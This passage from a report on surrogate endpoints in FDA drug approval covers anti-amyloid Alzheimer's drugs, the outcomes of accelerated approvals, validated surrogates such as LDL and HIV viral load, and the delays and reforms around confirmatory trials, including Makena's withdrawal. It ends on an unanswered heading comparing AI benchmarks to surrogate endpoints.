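Lecanemab, which Biogen developed with the Japanese company Eisai, was a better test of the surrogate. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in January 2023, again because it reduced amyloid. This time, a large trial, Clarity AD, had already found that the drug slowed decline. The FDA converted the approval to a regular one that July. Donanemab, from Eli Lilly, received regular approval in July 2024 after the TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 trial.

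The table shows how much patients worsened on CDR-SB over about 18 months. The aducanumab figures are for the high dose.

| Trial | Drug | Worsening on placebo | Worsening on the drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | Aducanumab | 1.74 | 1.35 | 0.39 better |
| ENGAGE | Aducanumab | 1.56 | 1.59 | 0.03 worse |
| Clarity AD | Lecanemab | 1.66 | 1.21 | 0.45 better |
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | Donanemab | 2.42 | 1.72 | 0.70 better |

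Another antibody, gantenerumab, failed in two large trials in 2022 although it lowered amyloid. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes it as a drug that removed substantial plaque without helping patients. Chen and colleagues argue instead that its moderate reduction in amyloid gave a correspondingly small benefit. Gantenerumab removed less plaque than the successful drugs, and its small effect on CDR-SB became statistically significant when its makers combined the two trials.

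### Is the benefit large enough to matter?

Most researchers accept that lecanemab and donanemab slowed decline in their trials. They disagree about whether patients or families would notice.

Lecanemab's average benefit was 0.45 points, slightly less than the half point that is the smallest change a clinician can record in any of the six areas. But an average can hide large differences between patients. Nine in ten patients could have gained half a point, or fewer than a quarter could have gained two points and the rest nothing.

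Treatment delayed decline by an estimated four months in EMERGE and five months in the lecanemab and donanemab trials. These estimates assume that patients on placebo worsened at a steady rate, and measure how much earlier they would have reached the treated group's final score. Treatment requires regular infusions and repeated MRI scans, and it carries a risk of brain swelling, which appeared on the scans of about 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent on donanemab.

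The most sceptical recent assessment is an April 2026 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 17 trials of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies, with 20,342 people. The reviewers concluded that after 18 months the drugs' effect on cognition and dementia severity is "trivial", and their effect on daily functioning is small at best. Brain swelling developed in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers also concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring meaningful benefits, and that researchers should turn to other mechanisms.

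Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the Cochrane review. Fifteen of its 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or left the market, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Averaging solanezumab, which removed very little plaque, with donanemab, which removed most of it, reveals little about either drug. The average is also a poor test of whether removing amyloid helps, because many of the patients still had most of their amyloid. The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, still considers the drugs a valid approach but "not a silver bullet", as quoted in Clinical Services Journal's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect, Cochrane review finds*.

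This objection weakens Cochrane's conclusion about amyloid more than its conclusion about the size of the benefit. HealthDay reports a pooled effect on CDR-SB of 0.12 standard deviations, which is about 0.23 points if scores vary as much as Biogen assumed when it planned its trials. Lecanemab's effect was about twice as large, or roughly half a point, and donanemab's was about three times as large, or roughly 0.7 points. A reader who considers half a point too little will not be much more impressed by donanemab's result.

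The drugs' effect after 18 months matters more. If they keep slowing the disease, the gap between treated and untreated patients should widen every year, and a small early difference could become valuable. If the gap stays the same, patients gain a few months. The placebo-controlled trials were too short to show which will happen, and the Cochrane reviewers list this as an important limitation.

### How well does amyloid predict the benefit?

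Ren and colleagues tested trial-level surrogacy directly, by asking whether drugs that remove more amyloid also slow decline more. They combined 23 randomised trials of seven antibodies, which gave 39 comparisons with placebo. They measured amyloid as a ratio between the signal in the outer brain and the signal in a reference region on the scan. Across all the drugs, the relationship was approximately

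$$\text{benefit in CDR-SB points} \approx 0.03 + 1.41 \times \text{reduction in the amyloid ratio}$$

The 95 percent interval for the slope (0.60 to 2.21) excluded zero, and the trials lay fairly close to the line. By this standard, amyloid is a good surrogate for CDR-SB. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern among the newer antibodies. The correlation between the effects on amyloid and CDR-SB was 0.78, or 0.84 without ENGAGE's high-dose group.

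The relationship is less certain than these figures suggest. Ren and colleagues found only a weak relationship when they used a second cognitive scale and no evidence of one with a third, although fewer trials had reported those scales. When they analysed each drug separately, every estimate was too uncertain to show a relationship. When they borrowed information from the other drugs, they found a moderate relationship only for aducanumab and lecanemab. They found none for bapineuzumab, which had at least as much data as those two. They warn that the relationship may not hold for new antibodies.

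Their equation also gives a rough estimate of how much clearing amyloid can help. In EMERGE, the high dose of aducanumab lowered the ratio by about 0.28 compared with placebo. The equation predicts a benefit of 0.42 points from that reduction, close to the 0.39 observed. The surrogate threshold effect, the smallest reduction that predicts any benefit with 95 percent confidence, is about 0.18, or somewhat more after allowing for uncertainty in the fitted line. The early antibodies lowered the ratio by 0.1 or less.

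If removing 71 percent of the plaque lowers the ratio by 0.28, removing all of it would lower it by about 0.39. The predicted benefit would be about 0.6 points on CDR-SB over 18 months, or 0.9 with the steepest slope in the interval. On these figures, amyloid can show whether a drug is likely to slow decline on CDR-SB, but even a drug that removed all the plaque would probably bring only a modest benefit to patients who already have symptoms.

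The "reasonably likely" standard does not require the FDA to predict how large the benefit will be. This matters more as companies test these drugs in people who have amyloid but no symptoms, because a trial in this group would take many years to show a clinical benefit. In 2024 draft guidance, the FDA proposed that biomarkers could serve as the main endpoint at this earliest stage. Removing amyloid before it has done much damage might help more than removing it later, but the trials behind the equation were in people who were already ill. The AHEAD 3-45 trial is testing lecanemab in people without symptoms.

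## How often do surrogates turn out to be right?

Rosiglitazone, aducanumab and the antiarrhythmic drugs became famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often surrogates mislead. To estimate that, researchers have to check what later trials found about every drug the FDA approved on a surrogate in a given period. Several groups have done this for accelerated approvals. About half of the cancer drugs with results helped patients live longer or better, but many others have no results.

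### Counting the approvals

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA from 2013 to 2017. It counted uses because one drug may have separate approvals for several cancers. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 uses. They had shown neither benefit for 19, and the other 7 had no results yet.

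The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so the record looks better by the agency's own standard. But the agency often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. Among 48 conversions of drugs first approved from 2013 to 2023, 19 relied on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (how long patients live without their cancer growing) and 7 on tumour shrinkage. The FDA made the remaining conversion despite a negative trial.

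Patients might value a delay in tumour growth even if they live no longer, but trials seldom establish this. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer uses that gained accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022 and later converted to full approval. Survival improved in 34 of the confirmatory trials. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. Results were more favourable on a European rating scale that weighs several kinds of benefit against side effects, with 46 of the 98 trials it could rate showing high benefit.

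*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) looked only at survival for 90 cancer drug uses approved from 2012 to 2020. By late 2024, 27 had a proven survival benefit, 30 had none, and the benefit of the other 33 was unknown.

Outside cancer, we know whether the surrogate was right for far fewer drugs. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) describes a study of all 50 non-cancer products, including 12 vaccines, that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2024. The FDA had converted 19 of them to full approval, nine based on clinical outcomes and ten based on surrogates. For seven of the 19, it relied on the same endpoint as in the original approval. Three products had left the market, and 28 still had accelerated approval.

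| Approvals | Total | Benefit shown | Benefit not shown | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 2013–2017, survival or quality of life (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff) | 46 | 20 | 19 | 7 |
| Cancer, 2012–2020, survival only (Naci and colleagues) | 90 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| Non-cancer, 2013–2024, any clinical outcome (AJMC) | 50 | 9 | 3 (withdrawn) | 38 |

In both cancer studies, which overlap, about half of the uses with results showed a benefit (20 of 39 and 27 of 57). The uses still awaiting results may do worse. Tibau and colleagues found that converted uses with a survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to reach regular approval, compared with 3.70 years for the others. Part of that gap may be because a trial can detect a large benefit sooner.

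These counts also leave out most cancer approvals. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a 2026 study in JAMA found that most adult cancer approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals that expanded a drug's uses based on surrogates. Without required confirmatory trials, it is harder to tell whether these drugs succeed more or less often than those given accelerated approval.

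### Disproved, not shown and never tested

Critics often say that a drug has "no proven benefit". Occasionally this means that a trial disproved the benefit, as CAST did for encainide and flecainide. More often it means that a trial measured survival and found no statistically significant gain. This is weaker evidence, because the trial may have been too small or too short, or patients in the control group may have switched to the new drug and obscured the difference. The 30 uses with no survival benefit shown in Naci and colleagues' study cover both drugs that do nothing for survival and drugs with a benefit that the trials missed, and the study does not separate them.

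In NSABP C-07, a large trial of the colon cancer drug oxaliplatin, 80.3 percent of patients who received the drug with standard chemotherapy were alive after five years, compared with 78.3 percent of those who received standard chemotherapy alone. The difference was not statistically significant. Someone counting successes from that trial in 2008 would have recorded oxaliplatin as having no survival benefit, although another trial had already found one in patients with stage III disease.

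For many drugs, nobody has tested whether the surrogate was right. Of the 33 unknown uses in Naci and colleagues' study, 11 had only trials without a control group, so survival could not be compared. Another nine had immature survival data. Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022), in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, looked at 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main endpoint, so the trials could succeed without showing whether patients lived longer or felt better.

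Such gaps tend to last. Ian Liu, who led the study of non-cancer products, told Jeff Craven (2025) of RAPS that the FDA cannot require more clinical trials after conversion, and that companies have little reason to risk a negative result. Even a successful confirmatory trial may not answer the original question. In 30 of the 48 cancer conversions, the regular approval was for a different use from the accelerated one, often an earlier stage of treatment.

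### How closely do surrogates track survival?

Every drug in these counts improved its surrogate, or the FDA would not have approved it. A fairer test measures trial-level surrogacy across many trials, including trials of drugs that failed.

Shahnam, Hitchen and colleagues did this with 675 late-stage trials in solid tumours, covering 350,112 patients, in *Objective response rate and progression-free survival as surrogates for overall survival*. The trial-level R-squared was 0.38 for progression-free survival and 0.10 for the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Chance errors in each trial lower these figures, so the true relationships are probably somewhat stronger. Even so, a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage was nearly useless for predicting its effect on survival.

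The FDA's own analyses are not much more encouraging. In *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology*, Walia, Haslam and Prasad (2022) found 15 analyses that the agency had published since 2005. Only one reported a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival. It covered eight trials in newly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia, with event-free survival as the surrogate, and found a correlation of 0.93.

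Results for a single cancer can also conflict. In Shahnam and colleagues' study, melanoma had the highest R-squared for progression-free survival, at 0.72. In an FDA analysis of 13 melanoma trials, the correlation was only 0.27, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.07. The two groups used different sets of trials, and the FDA's set was small enough that a few unusual trials could change the result.

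Surrogates usually exaggerate a drug's relative effect. The ASCO Post reports an analysis of 234 randomised trials behind FDA approvals of new cancer drugs. The drugs reduced the rate of progression or death by 43 percent, but the rate of death by only 27 percent. The median gains in time were closer, at 3.3 months before progression and 2.8 months of life. So approved cancer drugs extend life on average, though not by much.

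For chronic diseases other than cancer, the main problem is missing evidence. Wallach and colleagues (2024) examined 37 surrogates that the FDA accepts for these diseases. For 22 of them, they found no published meta-analysis linking the effect on the surrogate to any clinical outcome, as RAPS reported. Where an R-squared was available, the evidence was strong for 10 of 59 pairs of surrogate and outcome. Some of the 22 may be good surrogates that nobody has checked.

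### Surrogates that held up

HIV viral load succeeded as a surrogate after an earlier one, CD4 cell count, had disappointed. *Surrogate endpoints* describes a large placebo-controlled trial, published in 1993, in which zidovudine affected the CD4 counts of infected people without symptoms but did not slow their disease or reduce deaths. A small rise in CD4 cells may mean little if the virus keeps multiplying, whereas viral load measures the virus itself. *A superiority of viral load over CD4 cell count when predicting mortality* explains that suppressing the virus allows CD4 cells to recover, reduces illness, and makes drug resistance less likely to develop.

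The Common Drug Review advises Canada's public drug plans on which drugs to cover. *Surrogate outcomes*, a study of the programme, found that its reviewers also accepted viral load in every HIV submission, but did not accept HbA1c for two of three oral drugs for type 2 diabetes.

LDL cholesterol has the largest body of trial evidence. In 1992 the FDA said that lowering cholesterol had a clearer effect on coronary disease than on survival. Statin trials later showed that it improved survival too. *Ezetimibe and Improving Cardiovascular Outcomes* cites a meta-analysis of 27 trials with 174,000 participants. For each reduction in LDL of about 40 mg/dL (roughly 1 mmol/L), major cardiovascular events fell by 20 to 25 percent and deaths from all causes by 10 percent.

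Larger reductions in LDL also bring larger benefits. In the Heart Protection Study of 20,536 people, lowering LDL from about 4 to 3 mmol/L reduced vascular deaths by about a sixth and other major vascular events by about a quarter. Lowering it from 3 to 2 mmol/L did the same, according to *The effects of cholesterol lowering with simvastatin on cause-specific mortality*.

Trials of other LDL-lowering drugs make it less likely that statins help for some reason unrelated to LDL. *Lipid-Targeted Atherosclerotic Risk Reduction in Older Adults* describes a meta-analysis of 29 trials in people aged 75 and over, including trials of ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors, which lower LDL by different mechanisms than statins. Major vascular events fell by 26 percent for each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL, with no significant difference between statins and the other drugs.

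In cancer, the best example is disease-free survival (how long patients live without the cancer coming back) after surgery for colon cancer. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) graded 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates in colorectal cancer. Disease-free survival was the only one with consistently high-quality evidence, and its median R-squared was 0.92.

Fleming had warned that the early evidence for this surrogate came entirely from treatments based on fluorouracil. Oxaliplatin, a platinum drug that doctors add to fluorouracil, provided a new test. In 2004, the MOSAIC trial showed that 78.2 percent of patients who received oxaliplatin were free of disease after three years, compared with 72.9 percent of those who did not (*The role of targeted agents in the adjuvant treatment of colon cancer*). In 2007, the investigators reported that 73.0 percent of stage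 III patients were alive with oxaliplatin and 68.6 percent without it (*Updates in Gastrointestinal Oncology*). The surrogate had correctly indicated this survival benefit about three years earlier, but *Paradigm Shifts in Perioperative Management of Colorectal Cancer* notes that the trial showed no significant survival benefit in stage II.

### One surrogate in two cancers

Bevacizumab, a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels feeding a tumour, is the usual example of how a surrogate can work in one cancer and fail in another. In advanced colorectal cancer, it extended median survival by 0.39 years, or nearly five months, according to *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*. In 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer because it improved a surrogate, progression-free survival. Later trials found no improvement in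 overall survival or quality of life, and the FDA withdrew that approval.

*Proxy Praxis* (Institute for Progress, 2025) concludes that progression-free survival is highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer but has little validity in breast cancer. The colorectal conclusion now looks too optimistic. In the 2026 grading of colorectal surrogates, progression-free survival in metastatic disease had a median R-squared of 0.55, based on low-quality evidence. Burzykowski's figure of 0.93 also fell to about that level when the one unusual trial was removed.

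The breast cancer half has better support. Walia and colleagues list an FDA analysis of 13 trials in metastatic breast cancer. In that analysis, the clinical benefit rate (the share of patients whose tumours respond or stay stable) correlated fairly well with progression-free survival (0.72) but hardly at all with overall survival (0.10).

The difference may depend partly on how long patients live after their cancer progresses. If they die soon afterwards, as most did in the ovarian cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues studied, there is little time for anything else to alter survival. If they live for years and try several other treatments, an early advantage can disappear or become too small for a trial to detect. A surrogate that once worked may therefore become worse at predicting survival as treatments improve and patients live longer after progression.

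### What is earlier access worth?

Tibau and colleagues estimate that accelerated approval saves about three years. Surrogates in general may save less. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a review of prostate cancer drugs, cites an analysis that found they save relatively little time.

When a drug works, even a one-year delay in approval matters. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates that approving bevacizumab a year sooner for colorectal cancer could have gained about 23,000 life-years in North America. This is an upper limit because it assumes every eligible patient would have received the drug.

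Naci and colleagues estimated how much early access to cancer drugs extended the lives of people on Medicare. By the end of 2020, about 179,000 of them had received a drug under accelerated approval, before that approval was converted to regular approval or withdrawn. They gained about 76,000 life-years by 2022, an average of five months each. An industry-sponsored study estimated a gain of 263,000 life-years for the whole United States. The estimates differ partly because Medicare patients receive only a little over half of US cancer diagnoses. But the industry study also left out 47 percent of eligible uses and relied partly on non-randomised data, so the lower estimate is more credible.

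The life-years gained were distributed very unevenly across the 90 uses. Three of them, all involving immunotherapy for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the total. A programme in which most drugs fail to extend life can still do a lot of good if it speeds up a few exceptional ones, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of its value.

But early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, including $11.9 billion for uses with no survival benefit. The average cost per life-year gained was about $263,000, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts commonly treat as good value. The cost ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. These figures leave out the side effects of drugs that did not help patients, any improvement in quality of life, and survival gains after 2022.

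Surrogates may also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Companies usually file for a patent near the time of discovery, so each extra year of trials leaves one less year of sales without competition. The Institute for Progress points out that this discourages research on diseases that patients survive for a long time, including early-stage cancers, because a survival trial would take too long. It cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where surrogates supported 92 percent of approvals, with solid tumours, where they supported 53 percent. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research spending. The study estimated that starting sales a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

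This is a good argument for finding reliable surrogates, but a weaker one for accepting doubtful ones. Blood cancers and solid tumours differ in more than the length of their trials, so surrogates don't account for all of the 112 percent. A poor surrogate also attracts investment in drugs that improve the surrogate but may do nothing for patients.

### What reliable surrogates have in common

Viral load, LDL and disease-free survival in colon cancer all measure something close to the cause of the harm. Viral load measures the amount of HIV in the blood, and HIV causes AIDS. People born with very high LDL tend to develop heart disease early, and people with mutations that keep it low develop heart disease less often. When patients die of colon cancer after surgery, it is usually because the cancer has returned.

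A plausible mechanism is not enough, since extra heartbeats, glucose and amyloid all had one. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* distinguishes evidence about why a marker should matter from trial evidence that it captures a treatment's effect on patients. LDL and disease-free survival have both kinds. The LDL trials cover several types of drug and show that larger reductions bring larger benefits. They also show that the drugs had no harm large enough to cancel the benefit, which measuring LDL alone could not have shown.

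Researchers could gather that evidence only by running many outcome trials. Validation is slow even when the trials are already done. A project to qualify bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials began in 2013 and used data that researchers had been collecting for decades. The FDA qualified the measure in December 2025.

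## What happens when the promised proof comes late or fails?

Under accelerated approval, the FDA approves a drug early in exchange for the company's promise to run a confirmatory trial. The company can sell the drug right away, but patients may wait many years to learn whether it works.

### Why confirmatory trials are slow

When a company is already selling its drug, a successful trial mostly protects existing sales, and a failed one may end them. Say a hypothetical drug earns $200 million a year and has an even chance of failing its trial. Each year of delay is worth about $100 million to the company on average, because half the time an earlier result would have cost it that year's sales. The Federation of American Scientists adds that once the FDA has approved a drug on a surrogate, the company has little commercial reason to find out whether the surrogate predicts anything.

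Companies also have some incentives to finish confirmatory trials. They often use the trial to win approval for an earlier stage of the disease, which brings in more patients. Insurers can also refuse to pay without better evidence, as Medicare did when it restricted coverage of aducanumab.

Recruitment also becomes harder after approval. In a randomised trial some patients get a placebo or an older treatment, and few will enrol if their doctor can prescribe the new drug. This problem came up at an October 2022 FDA hearing on Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, quotes the patient representative on the advisory committee. Asked to join a randomised trial while the drug was on sale, she said, "I would find a way to get it." Another member wondered how doctors could explain to patients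 that experts did not know whether the drug worked.

Makena's maker, Covis Pharma, cited surveys of patients and doctors to argue that a new trial would be easier if the drug stayed on the market. One committee member agreed that people would hesitate to take a drug the FDA had withdrawn, but most of the committee thought that keeping it on sale would make recruitment harder. Celia Witten, the FDA official who presided over the hearing, agreed with the majority, but she thought the FDA should base its decision mainly on the drug's benefits and risks rather than on recruitment.

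### How long the proof takes

*Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) followed the 20 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By early 2013, companies had not fulfilled 50 of their 85 commitments to study the drugs further. Many of these commitments were for safety studies rather than confirmatory trials.

A newer count found a much higher completion rate, but it is hard to compare with the earlier one because it probably covered a much narrower set of studies. RAPS reported in July 2026 that Maximilian Siebert and colleagues had examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. They found 88 required or promised trials, and companies had completed 76 of them by the end of 2023. That is about one trial for every four drugs, whereas Moore and Furberg found more than four commitments per drug.

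*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes what happened with Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021, over the objections of some of its own experts, and ordered a safety study in 300 patients. By the autumn of 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, one of the risks the study was meant to measure. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the approval. Hilzenrath also found hundreds of other post-approval studies behind schedule.

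For confirmatory trials in particular, the best figures are for cancer. Tibau and colleagues found 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years, but a quarter of the withdrawals took almost eight years or longer. Among the converted uses, the wait depended strongly on the situation at the time of accelerated approval:

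| At the time of accelerated approval | Median wait if yes | Median wait if no |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmatory trial was already running | 2.78 years | 5.59 years |
| The label carried the FDA's most serious type of warning | 4.61 years | 2.90 years |
| The drug's benefit rated low on the European scale | 3.81 years | 2.37 years |

The drugs with the weakest case for early access tended to stay on the market longest without proof of benefit. Companies may finish trials faster when they expect a good result, but a drug with a small benefit also needs a larger or longer trial to show it.

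Part of the wait is planned, because the FDA sets generous deadlines. For products outside cancer, the median planned time from accelerated approval to submitting the confirmatory trial was 4.64 years, according to AJMC. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined cancer drugs that regulators had approved based on trials without a control group. The FDA allowed more than five years for 34.2 percent of the confirmatory trials, compared with 2.9 percent in China. But most Chinese review reports give no definite deadline, so the gap does not show that Chinese companies finish sooner.

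While the promised proof is delayed, the FDA may approve more drugs on the same unproven surrogate. In 2016 it granted accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because a small trial showed a slight rise in the muscle protein dystrophin. Its advisory committee and its own scientists had recommended against approval. The FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. When the Federation of American Scientists published its memo, no completed study had confirmed that any of the four helped patients.

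Patients bear much of the burden of these delays. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 30,000 people on Medicare, 17 percent of those who received a cancer drug under accelerated approval, took it for a use that later lost its approval.

### Makena's twelve years on the market

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 for pregnant women who had already had a premature birth. In the trial behind the approval, fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The investigators had not designed the trial to test whether the babies were healthier, and it did not show that they were. The FDA judged that a reduction in premature births was reasonably likely to predict fewer deaths and serious illnesses among newborns. It used premature birth the way it uses a surrogate biomarker, although premature birth is an intermediate clinical endpoint.

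The main dates come from Witten's report and the FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval and requires a confirmatory trial |
| 2019 | The confirmatory trial fails |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes to withdraw the approval |
| 14 October 2020 | The company asks for a hearing |
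| 4 December 2020 | The company submits its evidence, after an extension |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place |
| 19 January 2023 | Witten recommends withdrawal |
| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and its generic versions |

The trial accounts for about eight of the twelve years. It enrolled 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the first trial, and most of them lived outside the United States. American women could already get the drug, which probably made it hard to recruit them. The trial found no significant effect on deaths and serious illness among newborns. It also found no significant effect on births before 35 weeks, the kind of measure that had got Makena approved.

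Covis accepted that the trial had not verified a benefit for babies. But it argued that the women in this trial had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first, so the drug might still help American women at high risk. Running the trial mostly abroad had given the company this reason to discount the result. The FDA's drug centre found no benefit in any subgroup the investigators had specified in advance. Covis relied on an analysis of 87 women, about 5 percent of the trial, that used a new outcome measure. Witten agreed with both sides that this analysis could only suggest a hypothesis.

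The advisory committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified the benefit. It voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena prevents premature birth, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during another trial. Several members stressed that nobody had proved the drug useless; the two trials conflicted, and they did not know whether it worked.

The withdrawal itself took two and a half years from the drug centre's proposal, under the expedited procedure in the regulations. The company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence, and its extension added only a few weeks. Two later steps took three-quarters of the time. The FDA took eight and a half months to grant the hearing and then 14 months to prepare for it, which included choosing committee members and settling disputes with the company over documents.

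Many doctors stopped prescribing Makena before the FDA acted. Covis said that use had fallen by 45 percent since the trial's publication, though more than half of the earlier use continued. Some patients told the hearing that the drug had helped them, and medical and patient groups supported keeping it. According to Fortune (2023), it was the only drug approved in the United States to reduce the risk of another early birth. Covis argued that withdrawal would leave women without an option, especially in minority communities, where premature birth is more common. One committee member replied, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." Witten added that keeping an ineffective treatment on sale might discourage companies from developing a better one.

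The final decision did not settle what to do about versions of the hormone that pharmacies prepare themselves, which women had used before 2011. BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA's leaders left that to the drug centre.

### When the confirmatory trial also uses a surrogate

Covis offered to run another randomised trial of Makena, but it would again have measured premature birth. Witten pointed out that even a successful trial could not have confirmed a benefit for babies. To confirm that benefit, Covis proposed to rely on a separate observational study of whether fewer premature births mean healthier newborns.

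The FDA often accepts confirmatory trials that also rely on surrogate endpoints. Among the products outside cancer, surrogates were the main outcome about as often in confirmatory trials as in the trials behind the original approvals. This is reasonable if the second surrogate is much better than the first, as viral load was for HIV. In cancer, progression-free survival is a smaller improvement on tumour shrinkage. A company can meet its obligation this way without showing whether the drug helps patients, so counts of completed trials can make the system look more successful than it is.

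### What Congress changed in 2022

In December 2022 Congress amended the law on accelerated approval. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterward. It must also set the conditions for the trial by the date of approval, which according to RAPS may include enrolment targets and other milestones. Companies must report regularly on their progress. For withdrawals, the law replaced the kind of hearing Makena had with a meeting, a written appeal and a period for public comment. It exempted cases already in progress, so Makena's continued under the old rules.

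FDA Law Blog (2025) notes that the FDA could already withdraw a drug when a company neglected its trial. The more important change gives the FDA influence before approval, when the company most wants something from the agency. Starting the trial early also helps with recruitment, because patients can't yet get the drug elsewhere.

How much this helps depends on what "underway" means, since a company could register a trial and then let it stall. According to Sava (2025), a draft guidance from January 2025 says that the trial must have a target completion date, the company must show progress, and patients must have begun to enrol. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) reports that the FDA generally intends to enforce the requirement. Richard Pazdur, who then led the agency's cancer centre, went further, saying in Citeline's *US FDA Writing Guidance On What ‘Ongoing’ Means For Confirmatory Trials*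 that he would refuse accelerated approval if the trial was not underway, even for a drug shown to be safe and effective.

In a 2023 draft guidance on cancer drugs, the FDA encouraged companies to plan a single randomised trial in which an early result could support accelerated approval and a later one could verify the benefit. In its general draft guidance of December 2024, the FDA said it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial of the drug's clinical benefit was not feasible.

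In May 2026, the FDA's website still marked *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) as a draft. Guidance does not bind companies or the FDA, and the agency can use its new legal powers without a final version of this guidance, but companies are less certain how it will apply them.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

It is too early to tell whether the law has made confirmatory trials faster, because the drugs approved since 2023 that already have results are necessarily those with fast trials. Judging by Tibau and colleagues' figures, starting trials before approval could cut the wait by about half. But the companies that started early may also have had more promising drugs or easier trials, so requiring an early start might help less.

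At least one recent withdrawal was much quicker than Makena's. The FDA gave the lung cancer drug Zepzelca accelerated approval in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the confirmatory trial enrolled 724 people and measured survival. Patients lived a median of 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on older chemotherapy. The maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the result on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval for this use on 30 September.

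That took less than four months, but Jazz had agreed to give up the approval, so the case did not show how the new procedure works when a company resists. Jazz also had less to lose than Covis, because Zepzelca kept a second approved use. Patients had still waited six years for the trial result.

### Policy in 2025 and 2026

While FDA commissioner, Martin Makary suggested a "conditional approval" for drugs with a plausible mechanism of action, according to Citeline's *FDA Expanding Accelerated Approval Through Guidance, Collaboration*. Depending on the details, this could require less evidence than accelerated approval, for which a company must at least show an effect on the surrogate.

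In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo dropped their plan to seek accelerated approval for a lung cancer drug after the FDA indicated that their data so far would not support it (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*). The agency was stricter in this one case, which may reflect the data for that drug more than a change in policy.

Future policy is hard to predict partly because the FDA has no permanent leader. Makary resigned in 2026, and the White House withdrew a nominee for the post in November. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner at the end of that month. Some analysts expect the agency to go without a full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

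Drug companies complain instead that they cannot tell in advance which surrogates the FDA will accept. PhRMA, the industry's main US trade group, said the draft guidance on accelerated approval describes an "uncertain standard", according to Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoint ‘Reasonably Likely’ Decision Process An ‘Uncertain Standard,’ Industry Says*. Other commenters also wanted a clearer path for developing acceptable endpoints.

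The complaint is fair, given that the FDA reversed its position on amyloid between 2018 and 2021. But a precise standard could easily be stricter, and if the FDA insisted on combined analyses of many trials, few new surrogates would qualify. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a more modest remedy. It wants the FDA to publish the evidence behind each surrogate in its table and have outside advisers review the table every year. It also wants the NIH to pay for large validation trials that companies have little reason to run.

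## In what sense is an AI benchmark a surrogate endpoint, and where does the comparison break?

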